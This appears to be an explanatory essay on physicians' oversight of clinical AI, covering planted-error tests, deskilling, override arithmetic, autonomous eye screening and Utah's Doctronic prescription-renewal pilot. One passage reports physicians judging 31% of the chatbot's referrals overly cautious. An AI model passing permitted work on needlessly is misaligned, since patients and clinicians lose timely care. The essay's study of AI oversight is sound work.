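A hospital could insert errors itself instead of waiting for them to occur. Airport security does something similar, with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it.

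If a hospital falsified one in 200 AI recommendations to test its physicians, a physician who sees 100 a day would meet about ten false ones a month. If the physician caught five, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, which is too imprecise to judge that individual. For a department of 20 such physicians, 200 tests a month would give an estimate within about seven points. The tests might also make physicians more careful, because each check would be more likely to find an error. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the false recommendations would raise the number of errors physicians meet by half. The extra care would help patients, but the hospital would be measuring physicians who are more alert than usual.

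If the department's physicians catch half of the planted errors, they accept 100 false recommendations about real patients every month. The software would have to withdraw each one before anyone acted on it, and it might not do so in time. A physician might tell a nurse to give the drug before entering the order, or tell a patient about a tumour that doesn't exist. The system could also crash after inserting an error and before withdrawing it.

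At a minimum, physicians should know that tests occur, an ethics committee should approve them, and the tests should exclude emergencies and dangerous drugs. The hospital should not discipline physicians over individual results, because those results are unreliable and because physicians who fear discipline would override more good advice. Even with these safeguards, the tests would put patients at risk in order to measure their physicians, and would give physicians a good reason to trust the software less.

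A safer test uses cases in which nobody is waiting for treatment. A radiology department could add old scans with known outcomes to the reading list, including some that the AI got wrong at the time, since real errors are more realistic than invented ones. The test takes the physician a few minutes, and the department has to keep the test reports out of patients' records. This is harder in a clinic, where the patient is in the room, but a clinic could use simulated consultations instead. While these options exist, it is hard to justify giving physicians false advice about real patients.

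### Reading without the AI

None of these measures reliably shows whether physicians are losing the skill to work alone. RSR can also fail to show this loss, because it counts only cases in which the physician was right without the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases, and a physician working alone would be right in 60 of them. If the physician keeps the right answer in 40 of those 60 after seeing the AI's, RSR is 67%. If the physician's skill fades so that they would be right alone in only 30 cases, and they keep the right answer in 20, RSR is still 67%, but they catch half as many of the AI's errors.

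Periodic unaided reading would both reveal the decline and provide practice. Centres could arrange it by turning the AI on and off by date, as the Polish centres did. If the AI works, though, more adenomas would be missed while it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the ADR by 8.1 points. At that rate, if the AI were off for one examination in ten, about eight more patients in every 1,000 would have an adenoma but none detected. With still images, the physician can record a finding before seeing the AI's answer, so every case provides an unaided reading and no patient goes without the AI.

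Reliably detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 800 colonoscopies without AI in each period, which is feasible for a group of centres but not for most individual endoscopists.

### Who measures any of this

Few hospitals seem to have a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing an AI once it is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". This goes further than the finding, because a hospital can have such oversight without describing it in a paper. Even so, if formal oversight were common, at least one of the 12 studies would probably have mentioned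 it.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals did some monitoring of AI software after launch in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for changes in performance. Even good monitoring of the software can still leave a hospital unaware of whether anyone reads the output. The review *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* calls for research on measuring over-reliance and deskilling alongside the usual performance figures. Preparations before launch get more attention. For example, *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that a British hospital trust drew from its own deployments, which covers readiness for launch but not what clinicians do afterwards.

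Penda Health comes closest to measuring its clinicians' decisions, through its counts of warnings left red and its independent ratings of visits. The counts are a kind of override rate and have the same weakness, but the ratings show whether the care was good. But the ratings were part of a study, and paying physicians to review thousands of records is expensive.

Norway's national colonoscopy registry, Gastronet, routinely records what each endoscopist finds. Pedersen and colleagues used it to compare the same endoscopists before, during and after they used AI. Most other uses of clinical AI have no such record of how physicians performed beforehand, and a hospital already using the software can't go back to collect one.

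## Whether the physician should have the final say

Warnings, citations, second opinions and monitoring are all meant to help the physician overrule the AI when it is wrong, but a physician can also overrule it when it is right. If the AI alone is more accurate than a physician using it, the physician's power to override it may be hurting patients.

### Ninety-two per cent alone

The debate began with a trial in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined, scored a median of 92%.

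The physicians in the first group had the same model open, and the surviving transcripts show that they used it. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

The 92% is GPT-4's score on a points scale, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Each case offered at most two points for the final diagnosis but up to 12 for the findings for and against three possible diagnoses, which favours a system that can write out every finding in seconds. GPT-4's score also rests on only three runs through the six cases, so its lead over the physicians without AI could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. GPT-4 also relied on clinicians, who had already interviewed and examined the patients and summarised what they found. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the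 result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

The gap between physicians using AI and AI alone varies across later trials. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the Everett trial, cites Goh's result as its motivation. In that trial, physicians who saw the AI system's answer first scored within 2 points of the system alone. In the revised NOHARM study, however, physicians with access to GPT-5.4 scored below many AI systems working alone.

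### Worse together than apart

The same pattern appears outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
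|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The people, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI, where it was better than the people | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but where the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone reached 55%, and people with the AI's advice reached 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, physicians will become worse judges of the AI's advice on each task where it overtakes them.

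The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current LLMs, and many of the participants were students or crowd workers. The results also varied very widely. The researchers learned which of the two was better only after running the experiments, but a hospital would have to know which is better for its own patients before it could choose.

### Only the overridden cases matter

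Taking away the right to override changes only the cases in which a physician would have used it. Compared with always following the AI,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share of cases overridden} \times (a_P - a_{AI})$$

where $a_P$ and $a_{AI}$ are the physician's and the AI's accuracy in the overridden cases. The right to override therefore improves accuracy only if the physician is right more often than the AI in those cases.

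Suppose physicians override the AI 100 times. The physicians are right in 40 of these cases, the AI in 50 and neither in 10. The overrides correct 40 errors and introduce 50, so 10 fewer decisions are correct than if the physicians had accepted the AI's output.

A hospital might conclude that its physicians should stop overriding the AI. But the total can hide two very different kinds of override:

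| Reason for the override | Overrides | Physician right | AI right | Neither | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician knew something the AI did not | 40 | 28 | 10 | 2 | +18 |
| The physician read the same evidence differently | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 | −28 |
| All overrides | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 | −10 |

If the hospital discouraged only the second kind, a loss of 10 would become a gain of 18. Weighing the patient in the apixaban example belongs to the first kind.

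The overall accuracy of the physician or the AI doesn't settle the matter, because most cases never lead to an override. Here, two invented physicians each see 100 cases with an AI that is right in 90:

| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone | 80 | 88 |
| Overrides | 5 | 10 |
| Physician right / AI right / neither | 4 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 1 |
| Right with the AI and the power to override | 93 | 87 |

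Physician B is the better diagnostician but makes the AI's results worse. Physician A is 10 points less accurate than the AI but improves its results by objecting rarely and for good reasons.

Three of the studies described earlier can be put to this test by counting the final decisions that differed from the AI's answer:

| Physicians | Physician right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' lung pathologists | 26 | roughly 350 |
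| Chanda and colleagues' dermatology physicians | 31 | 61 |
| Radiologists looking for brain bleeds | 45 missed bleeds found, and nearly all false alarms dismissed | 12 |

The pathologists and the dermatology physicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI. The radiologists were right to overrule their AI, which raised many false alarms. The difference is probably due more to the software than to the specialty.

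Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes alike. If a wrong override means an unnecessary blood test and a right one prevents kidney failure, the benefit of 40 rescued decisions far outweighs the harm of 50 spoiled ones. In the first example, overriding does more good than harm if a rescued decision matters more than 1.25 times as much as a spoiled one.

### Letting performance decide

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would let measured performance decide whether physicians should defer to an AI, scrutinise it or collaborate with it. Under this rule, the lung pathologists might defer and the radiologists might keep scrutinising every flag. Collaboration would suit the physicians in NOHARM, because their plans and GPT-5.4's complemented each other.

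The rule works without assuming anything about who is better, but it needs a lot of data. A split of 40 to 50 in 100 overrides could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 700 overrides with known right answers. A physician who sees 100 outputs a day and overrides 2% of them would need about 350 working days to reach that number, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. A department of 20 such physicians would need less than a month, though it could take much longer to find out who was right.

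When physicians stop overriding the AI, the hospital also stops learning whether their objections would have been right. It might then not notice when a change in the software or the patients makes those objections right again. Physicians could avoid this problem by recording their own answer in a sample of cases, even when they follow the AI.

### Choosing which risks to take

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on the Goh trial, would keep part of the decision with the physician however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. Their argument concerns what happens next:

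1. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and no answer is correct for everyone.
2. Guidelines and trials describe the people whom researchers studied. Many patients have other diseases, difficult circumstances or different goals.
3. Good care therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".
4. A clinician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

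Some argue that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. Many defences of the physician's role leave out this condition.

The fourth step is the weakest. Having a stake can make physicians more careful, but it can also make them protect themselves, as in the thyroid example, where fear of a lawsuit made an unnecessary biopsy more likely. A hospital or a company can have a stake too. Parsons and Rodman could reply that a company can pay compensation but doesn't know the patient. That is true, but a physician with 12 minutes may not know the patient well either.

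The question is harder to answer for the first two steps. The 82-year-old in the apixaban example has to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. She may dread a disabling stroke most, or she may fear a bleed more because she watched her husband die of one. Whether a recommendation is right for her depends on how much each outcome matters, and somebody has to decide that. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, point out that developers build such value judgements into a tool's training data, outcome measures and risk thresholds, and that patients' feedback after launch can't correct them.

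AI may still help with treatment decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about what to do in five written patient cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. But experts wrote the scoring rubric, and the trial had no real patients who might have disagreed with it.

The patient's values are a reason for the patient to decide. A physician's final say serves those values only if the physician asks what the patient wants and changes the plan accordingly. An AI could also ask, and might have more time to listen.

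### An eye examination without an eye doctor

Some tasks need little of this judgement, and AI already does a few of them alone. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In autonomous screening, a staff member photographs the retina. No physician has to read the images before the software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

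*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* tested an FDA-authorised system of this kind on 105 clinic days, with 993 patients. Each specialist completed 1.59 patient encounters an hour on days with the AI, compared with 1.14 on the other days. Over eight hours, that is between three and four more patients. The trial measured productivity, so it doesn't show whether the AI missed more disease than a specialist would have.

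Screening photographs for eye disease suits autonomous software because there are only a few possible answers, most of the evidence is in the photograph, and a patient whom the software wrongly clears should be examined again later. Without the software, a patient may not be examined at all. An AI that is less accurate than a physician can therefore still prevent more blindness by reaching more people. Suppose 100 people have eye disease. If specialists examine 50 of them and detect 96% of those cases, they find 48. If software examines 80 and detects 85%, it finds 68.

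Vaccaro and colleagues also favour giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better, instead of having the human and the AI both make the whole decision. Only three of their 106 experiments tried this, and the results were encouraging but not statistically significant.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an LLM-era chatbot that renews prescriptions autonomously. In January 2026 the state temporarily waived some of its rules so that the company Doctronic could offer the service. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, but it may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

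The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of Doctronic's AI prescription renewal pilot. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after it goes to the pharmacy, and in the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The pilot was still in the first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

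In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. For every 100 renewals that the AI recommended, they made these decisions:

| | Of 100 recommended renewals |
|---|---|
| First physician agreed | 91 |
| First physician wanted more information, second physician would have renewed | 6 |
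| Both physicians wanted more information | 3 |

This is the closest thing to a test of the override condition in real care with a recent system. If the second physician's judgement is the standard, the first physicians' objections were right three times and wrong six times, so they reduced accuracy. They may still have been worthwhile. An objection usually meant a delay, such as waiting for a laboratory result. If an unsafe renewal does more than twice as much harm as a delay, the three justified delays prevented more harm than the six unnecessary ones caused. The sample was small, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and a second opinion doesn't prove what was best for the patient.

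A further weakness of the 91% agreement rate is that the reviewers were approving the AI's recommendation using information the AI had gathered, a situation in which physicians tend to accept too much. If they were complacent, the agreement rate would be high, and the state would take it as evidence that it can safely reduce the review. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to compare how often the AI disagrees with physicians against how often physicians disagree with one another. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the two rates are about the same. That is reassuring about ordinary differences of opinion, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. To test for that, some physicians would have to decide on renewals without seeing the AI's recommendation. The state has at least started an independent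 evaluation.

Physicians' organisations have objected. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the board's view that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making". The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision, but this will no longer be the case in the third phase.

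The evidence on safety is encouraging but early. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists first prescriptions for acne, further renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AI could eventually provide these without human review. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because when a chatbot renews a blood pressure drug, a physician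 has already made the diagnosis, chosen the drug and, ideally, discussed the alternatives with the patient.

Not all critics want a physician involved in every decision. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Bressman and others want AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, would give AI "as much autonomy as the evidence and safeguards justify", which is close to Zwaan and colleagues' rule.

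### What a signature provides

People who defend the physician's final say may have any of three reasons in mind, and a nominal sign-off, in which the physician approves the output without really assessing it, serves them very differently:

| Reason for a human decision | What it requires | Does a nominal sign-off provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Overrides that are right more often than the AI | No. A physician who never overrides adds no correct decisions. |
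| Accountability | Someone who answers for the outcome and could have decided otherwise | Only on paper. There is a name to sue or discipline. |
| The patient's own values | Someone who asks the patient and adapts the plan | No. |

Formal responsibility need not rest with a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system and preserves injured patients' right to seek legal remedies. But Stanford law professor Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about who would be accountable for an injury, so an agreement that replaces the physician's signature needs more careful drafting than Utah's has had so far.

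The three reasons also matter more in some decisions than in others. Whether a lung slide shows cancer does not depend on what the patient wants, so if an AI reads slides better than pathologists do, accuracy is a good argument for deferring to it, provided that the hospital answers for the mistakes. Whether to treat that cancer with chemotherapy depends heavily on the patient. Even if the physician should accept the AI's reading of the slide, they may be right to reject its treatment plan because the patient would rather have three good months at home than have chemotherapy.
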